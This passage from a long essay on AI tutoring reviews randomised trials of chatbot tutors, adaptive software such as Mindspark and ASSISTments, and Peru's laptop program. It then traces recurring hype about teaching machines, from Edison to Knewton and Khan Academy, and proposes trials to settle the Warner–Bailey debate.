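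The arithmetic supports this objection. If the assistant harmed only the students who used it, and 15% of them did, each user's grade would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to lower the average by 0.37. That drop would be larger than the gain Bloom claimed for tutoring. Use may have been higher in the matched courses than elsewhere, but it would have to be several times higher to make the figure believable.

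Something else probably lowered the grades. The researchers randomised only 30 instructors, rather than individual students. Instructors decide how strictly to grade and how many online activities to set, so a few strict graders in one group could produce a large difference by chance. Having an official chatbot may also have encouraged students to use other chatbots or led instructors to teach differently, but neither would be an effect of tutoring.

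The university seems to share some of these doubts. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the wider launch is on hold. It quotes the provost, Jennifer King Rice, who requested and co-authored the study, as saying "we don't have clear findings."

Jing Liu, who led the Maryland trial, also studied a mathematics tutor called Goblins with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a standardised test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Barshay notes that keener pupils may have done more problems and would have scored higher anyway, so this does not show that Goblins worked. The Maryland result likewise does not show that the tutor tested there did harm.

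Half of the pupils did two problems a week on Goblins, but only 6% used it for half an hour a week, which is a more common recommendation. A developer can greatly raise the share of pupils who meet its target by setting a lower one, so the first figure doesn't show that Goblins has avoided the 5 percent problem.

### Giving answers or withholding them

These trials suggest that students may let a tutor that gives answers replace their own effort, as in Turkey, but may not use one that withholds answers, as in Tennessee.

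| Trial | Response to a request for the answer | Use | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, ordinary chatbot | Usually gave it | Heavy enough to raise practice scores by 48% | 17% below students without AI |
| Turkey, hint version | Gave hints | Heavy enough to raise practice scores by 127% | About level with students without AI |
| Contractor and Reyes | Usually gave it | About 70% of students with access | 0.21 standard deviations higher after a week |
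| Tennessee | Gave hints | In 17% of sessions with a mistake, for the median pupil | 0.06 to 0.08 higher per year, for the whole program |
| Maryland | Usually gave it | About 15% of students, at least once | Grades 0.37 lower, probably for other reasons |

There is little evidence that withholding answers drives students away. In the university pilot, 17% of students tried Khanmigo, which was designed not to give answers, compared with 15% who tried Maryland's assistant, which did give them. Students in Turkey used a tutor that gave only hints a lot. Use seems to depend more on whether students have a particular reason to open the tutor at that moment. Maryland's students could also ask ChatGPT or another chatbot, so those who ignored the official assistant weren't necessarily working without AI.

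The other half of the dilemma has better support, since the Turkish students were randomly assigned and the ordinary chatbot lowered their exam scores. But answers did not have this effect at Middlebury. In the trial by Cao and colleagues, students who immediately got the answer and an explanation learned more than those who got hints first. Answers seem to do harm when they let students stop thinking, and students who expect to be tested and care about the result have a reason to keep thinking.

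A school can also supply that reason through its rules, such as the three-in-a-row mastery rule in the trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues. Getting the answer to one question helps little under this rule, because the pupil still has to solve the next one. The trial covered more than 6,000 pupils, again in Hamilton County. Unlike the Khanmigo trial, it randomly assigned pupils to the same practice platform with or without an AI tutor, and applied the rule to a random subset of them.

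The rule by itself led pupils to do more questions but did not clearly improve their scores a week later. The tutor slowed pupils down, and they finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake. A week later, on the question matching the first exercise, pupils who had both the rule and the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than pupils who had only the rule. That gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of practising the exercise at all.

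## Teachers, timetables and the programs that worked

The three-in-a-row rule could keep pupils thinking only after an adult had got them into a room, in front of a screen and logged in. Schools do a lot of this kind of work without anyone counting it as teaching. Somebody has to get pupils to start, keep enough order for them to carry on, connect the practice to that week's lesson and notice which pupils are lost.

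Designers of teaching machines have usually left these jobs to the school. Suppes's drill came after a teacher had taught the topic, and his tutorial program called for an adult when a child had tried every branch without success. Optimists might expect better technology to make these jobs unnecessary, and Peru's government made a similar bet when it bought more than 800,000 laptops for schoolchildren.

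### One Laptop per Child in Peru

Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the MIT Media Lab, inspired One Laptop per Child, a project that designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. Governments paid about $200 for each laptop, nearly half of what Peru spent per primary pupil in 2008. In *Technology and Child Development*, Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2012) write that the project's website offered little guidance on how to fit the laptops into lessons or what teachers should do with them.

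Cristia and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 319 small rural schools, of which 209 received laptops. After about 15 months, 82% of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school in the previous week, compared with 26% in the other schools. Pupils in the laptop schools scored only 0.003 standard deviations higher on average in mathematics and language, with a margin of error of about 0.11. They didn't read more either, although each laptop came with about 200 books and few of their families owned more than five.

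Unlike in the 5 percent problem, pupils were using the laptops, but they spent much of the time on word processing, games, music and recording sound and video. The laptops had no software directly linked to mathematics or language, and teachers had no clear instructions about which activities suited which part of the curriculum. *Ambitious laptop program gets mixed grades* (Bajak, 2012) describes a teacher at a school in Lima who asked second-graders to type the numbers from 200 to 300. The children knew the numbers, but many couldn't work the laptop well enough to type them. Sandro Marcone, the official who had taken over the program, told Bajak that Peru had chosen to "deliver the computers without preparing the teachers."

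Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, followed another 531 rural schools, again randomised, until 2019 to test whether results improved once teachers had a few years to learn how to use the machines. Second-grade examination results up to 2016 rule out an improvement of more than 0.05 standard deviations. The laptops had no detectable effect on later test scores, finishing school or enrolling at university, and the share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. The control schools eventually got some laptops too, but the findings were the same for the early years, when the difference in access was greatest.

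Peru planned a 40-hour training course for teachers. In a 2013 survey, 28% of teachers in the control schools had received some training on the laptops, and the share in the laptop schools was 35 percentage points higher. *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the research, found that the training had not measurably improved teachers' digital skills. Teachers in the laptop schools used computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the control schools, who used them for 3.7 hours.

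Peru's experience is strong evidence against simply handing out computers. It is weaker evidence about teaching machines, because most of the software on the laptops did not set questions and check the answers. Pupils might have learned something from the same laptops if they had come with a good mathematics program, even if teachers had ignored the laptops.

### Mindspark, after school and during it

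The Indian company Educational Initiatives makes such a program, called Mindspark. It gives each pupil a diagnostic test, then sets work at that pupil's level, whatever their grade. This matters in Delhi, where the average sixth-grader in one study was two and a half grades behind in mathematics, and pupils in the same class could be five or six grade levels apart.

In *Disrupting Education?* (2017), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian studied 619 pupils who had applied to after-school Mindspark centres. A lottery gave 314 of them free places for four and a half months. The centres offered 90-minute sessions six days a week. Pupils spent half of each session at a computer and the other half in a group of about 15, where an instructor helped with homework and went over basic ideas. The instructors needed no teaching qualification. Part of their job was to persuade pupils to keep coming and to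 make sure they worked while at the computers.

On average, the lottery winners attended about 50 of the 86 days and spent around 37 hours on the software, split among mathematics, Hindi and English. Winning the lottery raised test scores by 0.36 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.22 in Hindi. The researchers put the tests together themselves, using questions from several outside assessments. Educational Initiatives had designed some of those assessments, but the gains were about as large on questions from other sources.

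Winners did significantly better on their school's Hindi examination but not on the mathematics one. Mindspark had been teaching them mathematics from earlier grades, and the examination covered their current grade.

The centres also gave pupils an extra hour and a half of attention a day, which might have raised scores without any software. Muralidharan and colleagues doubt this because of a trial that Berry and Mukherjee ran in Delhi at about the same time. Pupils of similar ages had two hours of after-school tutoring, six days a week, in groups of up to 20. The tutors taught the official grade-level material without computers. After a year, the pupils showed no measurable gains. The software was therefore probably responsible for most of the gains in the Mindspark centres. But no group used the software without an instructor, and Muralidharan and colleagues warn against attributing their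 result to the software alone.

Although the program taught pupils well, all three centres closed soon after the trial because too few parents would pay even the subsidised fee of $3 a month.

Muralidharan and Singh (2025), in *Adapting for scale*, tested a version for the school day in Rajasthan, because public schools already have the pupils in the building. They randomly chose 40 of 80 schools for the program. Those 40 had about 6,500 pupils, and each class had six computer periods a week in place of other lessons. Pupils shared computers where there weren't enough. Each of the 40 schools also got a lab assistant, paid about $150 a month, who looked after the machines and helped pupils log in but did not teach. The class teacher was supposed to attend, answer questions and keep pupils working.

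After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were ahead by 0.22 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.20 in Hindi. Again, they did no better on school examinations. Some schools had added time for the two subjects, but the gains were nearly identical where the total time matched that of a control school. When observers visited, teachers were in the lab only about half the time, yet most pupils were working.

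In the third year, the program saved money by making each assistant cover three or four schools. Use of Mindspark soon fell to about half the previous year's level. The organisers saw this in the usage records and worked with the schools to fix the problems, and use had recovered by November. The estimated gain in mathematics for the year was 0.10, down from 0.14 the year before, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The gain per hour of use did not fall.

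Nobody randomised the staff cut, so something else may have contributed to the drop. But its timing suggests that the assistants had been doing an important job, even though they taught nothing. The recovery suggests that the job can be done without a person in every school, as long as somebody is watching the records and is prepared to call the school. That arrangement also cut the cost from about $37 per pupil per year to $25.

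### Homework that the teacher could see

Maine had been giving middle-school pupils laptops to take home since the early 2000s, with little evidence that their mathematics had improved. A trial there could therefore test what a program added when every pupil already had a computer. Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, randomly assigned schools to use a free website called ASSISTments or continue with their usual homework. They analyzed data from 2,850 seventh-graders in 43 schools.

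Before lessons began, undergraduates typed in all the homework problems from the textbooks that the ASSISTments schools used. Teachers could then set the same homework as before, in the same order, so the practice matched the lesson without extra planning. Pupils entered their answers at home, learned immediately whether they were right, and could get hints on some problems.

The teacher received a grid with a row for each pupil and a column for each problem, along with the percentage of correct answers and the most common wrong ones. If 18 of 25 pupils got problem 6 wrong and 11 of them typed the same wrong answer, the teacher could start the next lesson with that mistake instead of going through all the homework. Suppes had worried that such information would overwhelm teachers, but ASSISTments put it on one page, and the trial included training in using it.

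At the end of the year, the ASSISTments schools were 0.18 standard deviations ahead on a standardised test (Roschelle, Murphy and colleagues, 2017, *How big is that?*). Pupils who started with low scores gained the most. Social Programs That Work (2024), a review of programs tested in randomised trials, puts the overall gain at about 60% of what seventh-graders normally learn in a year.

Teachers now knew which problems to discuss, and Murphy et al. (2020) found that they used the reports to adapt their lessons. The study could not establish that this had produced the gain, and pupils may have benefited mainly from the immediate feedback. In an earlier trial with 63 pupils, those who got feedback from the computer straight away did better than those who got it from their teacher the next day. That trial lasted only two days, so it can't show what caused the gain over a year in Maine.

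A second trial began in 2018 with 63 schools in North Carolina. Teachers spent the first year getting used to ASSISTments, and the researchers planned to measure results in the second. Then the pandemic closed the schools. Only 43% of the teachers assigned to the program kept using it remotely, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation, and there was no end-of-year test.

The researchers instead used the state test at the end of eighth grade, a year after pupils had stopped using the program. Pupils from the ASSISTments schools were still ahead by about 31% of a normal year's gain. If eighth-graders usually learn about as much in a year as seventh-graders, that is roughly 0.1 standard deviations. The trial started with 9,073 pupils. What Works Clearinghouse's *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025) lists 5,991 in the analysis but still gives the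 design its highest rating. Gains in this field rarely last a year after a program ends, and this one lasted despite an interrupted school year.

### More than hindsight?

The US Navy's Digital Tutor also succeeded, easily beating a classroom course more than twice as long. Unlike schools, the Navy could order trainees to attend and could put each one to work 19 weeks sooner, a saving that might justify a very expensive tutor.

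| Program | Where it fitted in | Who kept learners working | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops in Peru | Wherever teachers or pupils chose | Teachers, without clear instructions | None detected |
| Mindspark, Delhi | After-school sessions | An instructor at the centre | 0.36 in mathematics |
| Mindspark, Rajasthan | Six periods a week | A lab assistant, and the teacher about half the time | 0.22 in mathematics |
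| ASSISTments, Maine | Ordinary homework | The class teacher | 0.18 in mathematics |
| Digital Tutor | A full-time course | The Navy | 3.18 on a test of the job |

In each of the successful programs, learners had a set time or task, and somebody expected them to do it. But patterns like this are easy to find once the results are in, and some of the failures fit this one too. In the federal software study, vendors trained the teachers, and pupils used the products during lessons but made no significant gain. Pupils in the Khanmigo trial had a supervised session every day and gained little. Muralidharan and Singh cite a trial of Khan Academy in Brazilian schools that found no significant effect on average, and a trial in India where computer lessons lowered scores when they replaced ordinary teaching.

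Better evidence comes from changing what the adults do in a program and comparing the results. Muralidharan and Singh describe research by Beg and colleagues on a video-based program in Pakistan, which raised scores when it also trained and involved the teachers and lowered them when it did not. The staff cut in Rajasthan also suggests that the adults' part matters, but it is weaker evidence. So a program will probably fail if nobody in the school takes charge of it, though putting somebody in charge doesn't guarantee that pupils will learn.

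The successful programs also connected practice with lessons in very different ways. ASSISTments followed the textbook problem by problem, while Mindspark largely ignored the official grade and started from what each pupil could do. Each approach seems sensible for its setting. Following the textbook would have been little use to a Delhi sixth-grader who was still struggling with third-grade arithmetic. The drawback of Mindspark's approach was that its pupils did not improve on the mathematics examinations that their schools and parents cared about.

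### Giving the help to the tutor

If an adult has to be there anyway, a language model could help the adult instead of the pupil. Researchers at Stanford University built Tutor CoPilot for people who tutor by text chat. A tutor who is unsure what to write can click to send the last ten messages, with names removed, to the model, which suggests replies. The tutor can ask for a different approach, such as a simpler question or a similar problem, and can edit the suggestion before sending it to the pupil, who communicates only with the tutor.

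The researchers tested it from March to May 2024 with 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that taught mathematics online to pupils in nine schools in the southern United States. They gave access to 388 tutors chosen at random. Only the tutors were randomly assigned, though FutureEd's *Research Notes* describes the pupils that way. J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* gives the share of the 1,013 pupils who passed a short test at the end of a session.

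| Pupils' tutors | With Tutor CoPilot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 66% | 62% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 65% | 56% |
| Less experienced tutors | 68% | 61% |

Weaker tutors with the program got about the same results as average tutors, or better. This is plausible, since an experienced tutor already knows what to ask next. According to FutureEd, tutors with access were also about ten percentage points more likely to get pupils to explain their thinking. But the test covered only that session's topic, and the study wasn't designed to measure effects on state examinations.

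Tutor CoPilot's model cost about $20 per tutor per year, but the school still has to pay the tutor, so the tool makes tutoring slightly better rather than much cheaper. FEV Tutor, which used the tool, had still stopped operating by January 2025. Eedi, which ran the supervised LearnLM trial, has adapted the idea.

Programs can also save money by having pupils split their time between a tutor and computer practice, so that each tutor can take more pupils. Muralidharan and Singh cite a trial by Bhatt and colleagues in which a program that combined the two produced gains similar to those of an earlier tutor-only version and cost 30% less. That saving is much smaller than one might expect from the price of a chatbot, but pupils still have a tutor who notices when they stop trying.

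Researchers at Stanford's National Student Support Accelerator argue that effective tutoring depends on "a relationship that keeps students showing up and engaged," as quoted in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. The center's director, Susanna Loeb, says the main finding about AI tutors so far is that very few pupils use them. Mark Angel, who runs the AI reading tutor Amira, replies that many independent studies have found his product effective. Both could be right if the studies measured Amira's effect when pupils use it as intended.

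### Teachers' objections and school bans

People who sell machines to schools have often blamed teachers for resisting them. Teachers had some reason to resist, because anyone who took the promoters' remarks seriously could reasonably fear for their job. Skinner had called the teacher out of date as a reinforcing mechanism, and in 2012 Negroponte told Bajak that he wanted to get tablets to children without needing "educators" to go to the village. In the 1960s, opponents twice tried to ban teaching machines by law.

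Teachers reasonably feared that machines would replace them, but the threat was smaller than it looked. Schools that bought programmed courses still needed a teacher. A law to protect teachers from the machines would have been mostly unnecessary, because the machines couldn't do their job.

Teachers can also resist a program because they have accurately judged what it is good for. Nearly all the teachers in Rajasthan found Mindspark useful for helping pupils understand ideas, but not for preparing them for examinations, and the trial's test results showed the same. If teachers elsewhere had dropped a similar program because their pupils had examinations to pass, its developers might have called them hostile to technology.

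Some teachers can't do what a program asks of them. Oscar Becerra, who ran Peru's laptop program until 2011, defended it partly by arguing that the government couldn't improve the teachers. He cited a national assessment in which more than 90% of teachers lacked basic mathematical skills. But the laptops didn't make up for weak teaching, and in Pakistan, leaving the teachers out made the results worse. Rajasthan's arrangement looks more promising, because the software supplied the mathematics and the adults only had to keep pupils working.

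Some school districts are now restricting AI. In September 2026, New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These rules limit pupils' use of AI, whereas the fear in the 1960s was about who would do the teaching. Privacy is a newer concern. In Las Cruces, New Mexico, after parents objected to Amira recording children's voices, the district turned off the recording feature and said it would stop using the program for tutoring.

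The Turkish experiment gives districts a good reason to worry about ordinary chatbots. But a rule against all generative AI would also block the version with teachers' hints, which did not cause the same harm, and it would do little to stop pupils from using chatbots for homework on their own phones. A ban on pupils' use could still allow tools like Tutor CoPilot, which only the tutor uses.

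## Why the promise returns, and what past failures can predict

Promoters blamed teachers for ignoring classroom machines long before schools had computers. In *Teachers and Machines* (Cuban, 1986), the education historian Larry Cuban traced the use of film, radio, television and the first desktop computers in American classrooms, and described a cycle in which this blame was the last stage.

The cycle starts when inventors, foundations or officials, and rarely teachers, predict that a new machine will transform learning. Academic studies give the prediction scientific credibility, but few teachers use the machine much. The disappointed promoters blame the teachers, until another invention comes along.

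Cuban has since revised his account of the role studies play. In an interview (Cuban and Jandrić), he says they come after the extravagant claims and find limited or unimaginative use. Both versions fit the history of Cognitive Tutor. Its developers' own trials reported gains of about one standard deviation, and RAND's much larger trial later found far smaller gains.

Cuban thinks teachers do accept some innovations. Whole-class teaching was itself new in the nineteenth century, and worksheets caught on because they kept most of a class busy while the teacher helped a few pupils. In his view, teachers adopt a tool when it helps them do something they had already decided to do. ASSISTments fits this description well, since it marked homework that teachers were setting anyway.

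### Edison's ten years

Thomas Edison made the best-known prediction about film. Cuban quotes him as saying in 1922 that the motion picture would largely replace textbooks within a few years, and that schoolbooks were about 2% efficient while film could reach 100%. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces the words to an interview in McClure's magazine that November. The usual version of the quotation omits a few phrases, including a complaint that books are "clumsy methods of instruction at best," but keeps the meaning. Edison gave no source for either percentage.

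He had been saying similar things for more than a decade.

| Date | Edison's prediction |
|---|---|
| July 1911 | Half an hour of film could teach more accurate geography than a teacher could in a month |
| November 1911 | Schools would rent films for $8 a week, and children would be so keen that nobody would need truant officers |
| July 1913 | Books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools", and the school system would change completely within ten years |
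| November 1922 | Film would largely replace textbooks in a few years |
| February 1925 | Textbooks would be obsolete as the main way of teaching in ten years |

The 1913 wording is reliable because a newspaper version of the interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, uses almost exactly the same words. That deadline passed in 1923, and in 1925 Edison gave himself another ten years.

By 1925 Edison also had an explanation for the delay. "When the educators failed to respond I lost interest," he said, adding that perhaps the world wasn't ready. Skinner later said much the same about Pressey's machine, blaming "cultural inertia". NYU's *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* points out that Edison was not a neutral forecaster, because he had a large financial stake in film.

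Teachers now use video a great deal, so Edison was right that it had a place in schools. He was wrong about how soon this would happen, and wrong that film would replace books.

Radio spread quickly through American homes, but a six-year study concluded in 1943 that schools had not accepted it as "a full-fledged member of the educational family." Television had more help, with the Ford Foundation paying for much of its early use in schools, partly to relieve a teacher shortage. Researchers generally found that pupils learned about as much from televised lessons as from ordinary ones. That would be a good result if the broadcasts saved the teacher's salary, but pupils, especially younger ones, still needed an adult in the room.

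None of these was a teaching machine, since a film or broadcast can't take a pupil's answer. So their history is better evidence about how schools adopt machines than about how much pupils can learn from a teaching machine.

### Forgotten history and inherited theory

Watters thinks the promise returns partly because the people making it don't know, or choose to forget, that others made it before. She told Young in *The Long and Surprising History of 'Teaching Machines'* (2021) that education technology suffers from "historical amnesia", which suits founders who present themselves as the first to have the idea.

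This is probably true of some founders, but several people in this history knew well what had come before them. Skinner corresponded with Pressey and explained in print why Pressey's machines had failed. Suppes knew that printed books had taken centuries to reach schools. They still promised a great deal, because each could name something his own machine did better.

Watters also argues that teaching machines embody a theory of teaching. A review of her book for the AAUP, the American professors' association, quotes the psychologist Eugene Galanter, who said in 1958, "These machines are a theory of teaching." On this account, Skinner's followers built his behaviourism into the machines' format of small units, immediate rewards and records of every response. Later designers who copied the format adopted his view of learning without having to argue for it.

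The argument works well for drill software but less well for the cognitive tutors, which Anderson's group based on a theory of how students reason. Yet Corbett claimed those tutors were solving the two sigma problem, so the promise seems to return even when the theory behind the software changes.

Michael Horn's review, *The Quest for an “Automatic Teacher”* (2022), praises Watters's research but not her conclusions. Horn, who has long promoted new technology in schools, argues that her own evidence shows flawed business models and production problems, not a failure to teach. He also points out that personalised learning includes human tutoring and Montessori schools, so a history of machines can't discredit personalised learning as a whole.

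Horn is largely right about Pressey, whose machine was expensive and misread its paper. But business problems with machines can't explain why programmed instruction declined even after publishers moved it into ordinary books.

Horn's other main reply is that Khan Academy has more than 100 million users, whereas Skinner's machine never spread. This shows that a digital program can spread, but the count includes people who watched only one video, and Horn concedes that whether such products successfully personalise learning is a different question.

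### Old routines and new money

Justin Reich, who studied the MOOCs, has an explanation that doesn't depend on a theory of learning. He and José Ruipérez-Valiente concluded that schools and universities rarely let a new technology disrupt them and instead domesticate it, fitting it into what they already do. Universities turned MOOCs into cheaper versions of the online degrees they had been selling for years. Similarly, the teacher in Lima who had pupils type out numbers was using the new laptops for an old exercise.

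Cuban made a related point in Education Week in 1996, suggesting that perhaps teachers made little use of computers because reformers had exaggerated what computers could do and ignored how schools work.

These arguments explain the disappointment better than they explain why anyone pays for the next machine. The most useful idea for explaining that comes from the sociology of expectations, which studies the effects of promises as well as whether they come true. A new technology needs money, staff and partners before it can produce results, and a bold promise helps to attract them. Once investors have paid, the developer has to sustain the promise. A rival who says only that a product might raise scores by 0.1 standard deviations will find it harder to get funding.

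Evidence comes long after a product launches. Khan Academy launched Khanmigo in March 2023, and the main results from Tennessee came out in 2026. A company that waited for such results before promising anything could run out of money. So the promise can return even if everyone involved is honest and has read the history.

### Knewton, the robot tutor in the sky

Jose Ferreira founded Knewton in New York in 2008. The company sold adaptive learning software, which used each student's answers to choose what to show next, a function VanLehn calls the outer loop. A student watched a video or read a passage, then answered multiple-choice questions. If the answers were wrong, the software offered something easier or tested the ideas that the topic depended on. It also used the records of similar students to predict which material would help.

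Knewton promised, as Edison had not, that its product would improve as more students used it, so it needed a very large number of students to become as good as it claimed. In 2011 the publisher Pearson agreed to bring in its nearly nine million college students, according to Fortune's *The race for education tech heats up* (2011). Pearson also helped lead a $33 million investment in the company, so Knewton's most important customer had a stake in its success.

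Ferreira's claims about Knewton grew. At a White House event in 2012, he said that it would be able to tell students what to eat for breakfast to do well on that day's test, according to Curmudgucation's *Knewton big name in ed tech bites dust* (2019). In 2015 he described the product to NPR as "a robot tutor in the sky that can semi-read your mind". GBH's *Meet the mind reading robo tutor in the sky* (2015) reprints the interview, in which education consultant Michael Feldstein called this snake oil.

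In e-Literate's *Yes, I did say that Knewton is “selling snake oil”*, Feldstein explained that he knew little about the software's value, because the only studies he had seen were of Pearson products and did not separate Knewton's contribution from Pearson's. He did not say the software was useless. A teacher who used one of these products commented that Knewton's part generated so many practice problems that she told students to pick the ones they found hardest.

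By August 2018 Knewton was borrowing $20 million, according to eLearningInside's *Wiley Education acquires Knewton*. In May 2019 the publisher John Wiley & Sons agreed to buy its assets for an undisclosed price. Flashes & Flames' *Wiley buys higher ed tech* (2019) reports that Knewton had raised more than $180 million by then, and that about 15 million students were said to have used courses that ran on it.

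Knewton's sale shows that the business failed, not that students learned nothing, and Horn's warning about confusing the two applies here too. Knewton could have afforded to test whether students learned, since the RAND trial of Cognitive Tutor cost about 3% of what Knewton raised.

### Sal Khan, from videos to AI

In March 2011 Sal Khan gave a talk about his teaching videos, with Bill Gates on stage. He said that pupils would watch lessons at their own pace, that teachers would get detailed data on who was stuck, and that the result would be "a global one-world classroom" (*Turning learning inside out with video*, 2011).

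Khan told Tes that use of Khan Academy fell during the pandemic once schools started their own online lessons, although having millions of pupils at home in front of screens had looked like an opportunity. He called the period "a huge step back" and thought pupils were tired of screens and schools had had no time to plan. That is plausible, since most of the teachers assigned to ASSISTments in North Carolina also stopped using it then.

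In 2023 Khan made his second big prediction, that AI would bring "probably the biggest positive transformation that education has ever seen" (Khan Academy, *Sal Khan's 2023 TED Talk*). The writer Freddie deBoer asked why anyone should trust this talk when the promise of the earlier one had failed. DeBoer thinks no revolution is coming, because social inequality and a more or less fixed individual potential determine how pupils do. He goes too far if he means that programs can't raise scores, because Mindspark and ASSISTments both raised them in randomised trials.

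Khan has since become more cautious, writing in his 2026 note that some of what he imagined will happen more slowly and some may not work out. AI turned out to be poor at producing lessons that match a school's standards, and it works better with material that people have written. In May 2024, he and his son demonstrated a tutor that could see their drawings and talk about them. He says these abilities were only starting to become available outside demonstrations two years later.

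In *And I Would Have Gotten Away With It Too*, Watters (2026) sees Cuban's cycle here, with pupils blamed as well as teachers. Her example is DiCerbo's remark that students aren't great at asking questions. But Khan Academy treated this as a fault in its product and rebuilt Khanmigo so that pupils no longer had to ask. Watters responds that pupils who didn't want the chatbot now get it anyway.

Khan also differs from Edison and Ferreira in that Khan Academy's program went through a two-year randomised trial and he discussed the results in public. He still made his promise before he had the evidence, but he changed it once he did.

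### Whole countries at once

Some governments have moved faster than the companies. Estonia announced in February 2025 that about 20,000 upper-secondary pupils would get AI tools that September, which left no time for a trial lasting a school year. In December 2025, El Salvador and Elon Musk's company xAI announced that the chatbot Grok would tutor more than a million public-school pupils over two years. Both governments chose to start at national scale, so any evaluation has to take place during or after the program.

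If a government in a hurry can't supply every school at once, it can still get good evidence by drawing lots to decide which schools start first, then comparing them with those still waiting. Researchers used random assignment during Peru's laptop program, which is why its results are clear.

### Does past failure predict anything?

How well the failures of earlier teaching machines predict the results of AI tutors depends on why those machines failed. If the causes still apply, AI tutors will probably disappoint too. But the record provides little evidence about AI tutors if the earlier machines failed because they couldn't do something that language models can do.

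Bailey and Warner (2025) take opposite sides in *AI Tutors*. John Warner, who taught writing for more than 20 years, bases his case mainly on past attempts. He lists Pressey, Skinner, Knewton, Amplify (which lost $1 billion of Rupert Murdoch's money), and a tutoring project that IBM abandoned in 2017 after five years.

In Warner's account, personalised learning programs all repeat the same steps. They place the pupil on a map of skills, choose material, get the pupil to use it, measure the result and place the pupil again. The hardest step is getting the pupil to use the material. Satya Nitta, who led the IBM project, said his team had missed the importance of engagement. Warner sees no reason why a chatbot that writes fluent replies would solve this problem.

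John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, accepts that teachers have heard such promises before. He compares them to Charlie Brown, running up to kick a football that Lucy always pulls away. But he thinks AI is different because books and the internet gave people information, while AI gives them expertise they can apply to their own problems. He expects tutors that can see a pupil's work, detect frustration in the pupil's voice and remember earlier sessions. He says critics often judge the technology by versions that are already out of date.

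Bailey also cites early trials, including one in Ghana of a mathematics tutor called Rori. Pupils who used it over WhatsApp for an hour a week gained the equivalent of an extra year of learning, at $5 per pupil. His list seems to include the Harvard physics trial twice.

Both men were writing in 2024, so later trials can test their claims. Warner claimed that language models lack the judgment to work out why a pupil has gone wrong. The LearnLM and StudentBench trials suggest he was wrong, at least in mathematics. He also wrote that there was no evidence that immediate feedback helps learning, but Corbett and Anderson had found a large benefit with the LISP tutor decades earlier. His worry about writing is more persuasive, because a pupil who gets help with every sentence may never learn to think through a whole essay.

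Warner was right about use, though, since pupils in Tennessee seldom used Khanmigo when they made a mistake. Bailey's hope that AI would motivate pupils has much less evidence than his claim that it can explain things.

The older record supports Warner here, because sophisticated machines have not reliably done better in schools than simple ones. ASSISTments, which mostly told pupils whether their homework was right, raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.11 for Cognitive Tutor's algebra course. The two programs had different pupils and tests, so the comparison isn't a fair one, but the figures give no reason to think that schools needed more sophisticated machines.

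Other obstacles did depend on the technology. Skinner's frames, PLATO's lessons and the cognitive tutors' rules took a great deal of expert work to write, but a language model can discuss almost any school subject without most of that work. Past failures that came from the work of writing lessons are therefore poor evidence about AI tutors built on language models.

Warner's list also leaves out Mindspark, the Navy's Digital Tutor and Georgia Tech's online degree, which all did well. History therefore gives good reason to doubt a revolution, but much weaker reason to expect no benefit.

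Whether a better model can get pupils to work remains in dispute. Perhaps pupils ignored Khanmigo because it helped only when asked and was tiresome to talk to, in which case better software may fix the problem. Or perhaps they work for a human tutor because they care what that person thinks of them, and would not feel that way about a program, however well it talks. The Python trial in Taiwan gives Bailey some support, since better-chosen problems roughly doubled the time students spent practising. Opening the chat window by default made no detectable difference at Khan Academy, which supports Warner.

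### What each side should expect next

Neither Bailey nor Warner gives numbers, but their arguments imply different results in trials that researchers could run now. The thresholds here are suggestions, based on the results of earlier programs.

| Trial | If Warner is right | If Bailey is right |
|---|---|---|
| A tutor that speaks first after a mistake, over two school years | Most pupils brush it off, and use falls once it is no longer new | Pupils work through most mistakes with it, and still do so in the second year |
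| The same exercises with and without the AI, and a standardised test after a year | The AI adds less than 0.05 standard deviations | It adds 0.10 or more |
| The same program with an older and a newer model | Use and scores are about the same | The newer model raises both |
| The same program with and without an adult to keep pupils working | Use falls sharply without the adult | Use holds up |

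Comparing an older model with a newer one is the most direct test, because the pupils, exercises and timetable stay the same and only the model's ability changes. It would also be easy to arrange, since a company can switch models without visiting a school.

A trial would need about 3,100 pupils to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.10, and about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting 0.05, even if researchers could assign each pupil individually. In the second year in Tennessee, the margin of error was about 0.08 either way, which is too wide to tell these two predictions apart.

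Both sides should also commit to the effect sizes they expect before the results arrive. Otherwise one side will see an effect of 0.07 as a breakthrough while the other sees it as another failure. Kizilcec and colleagues did this before their large trial of prompts in online courses, so it was clear afterwards how far the results fell short of their predictions.
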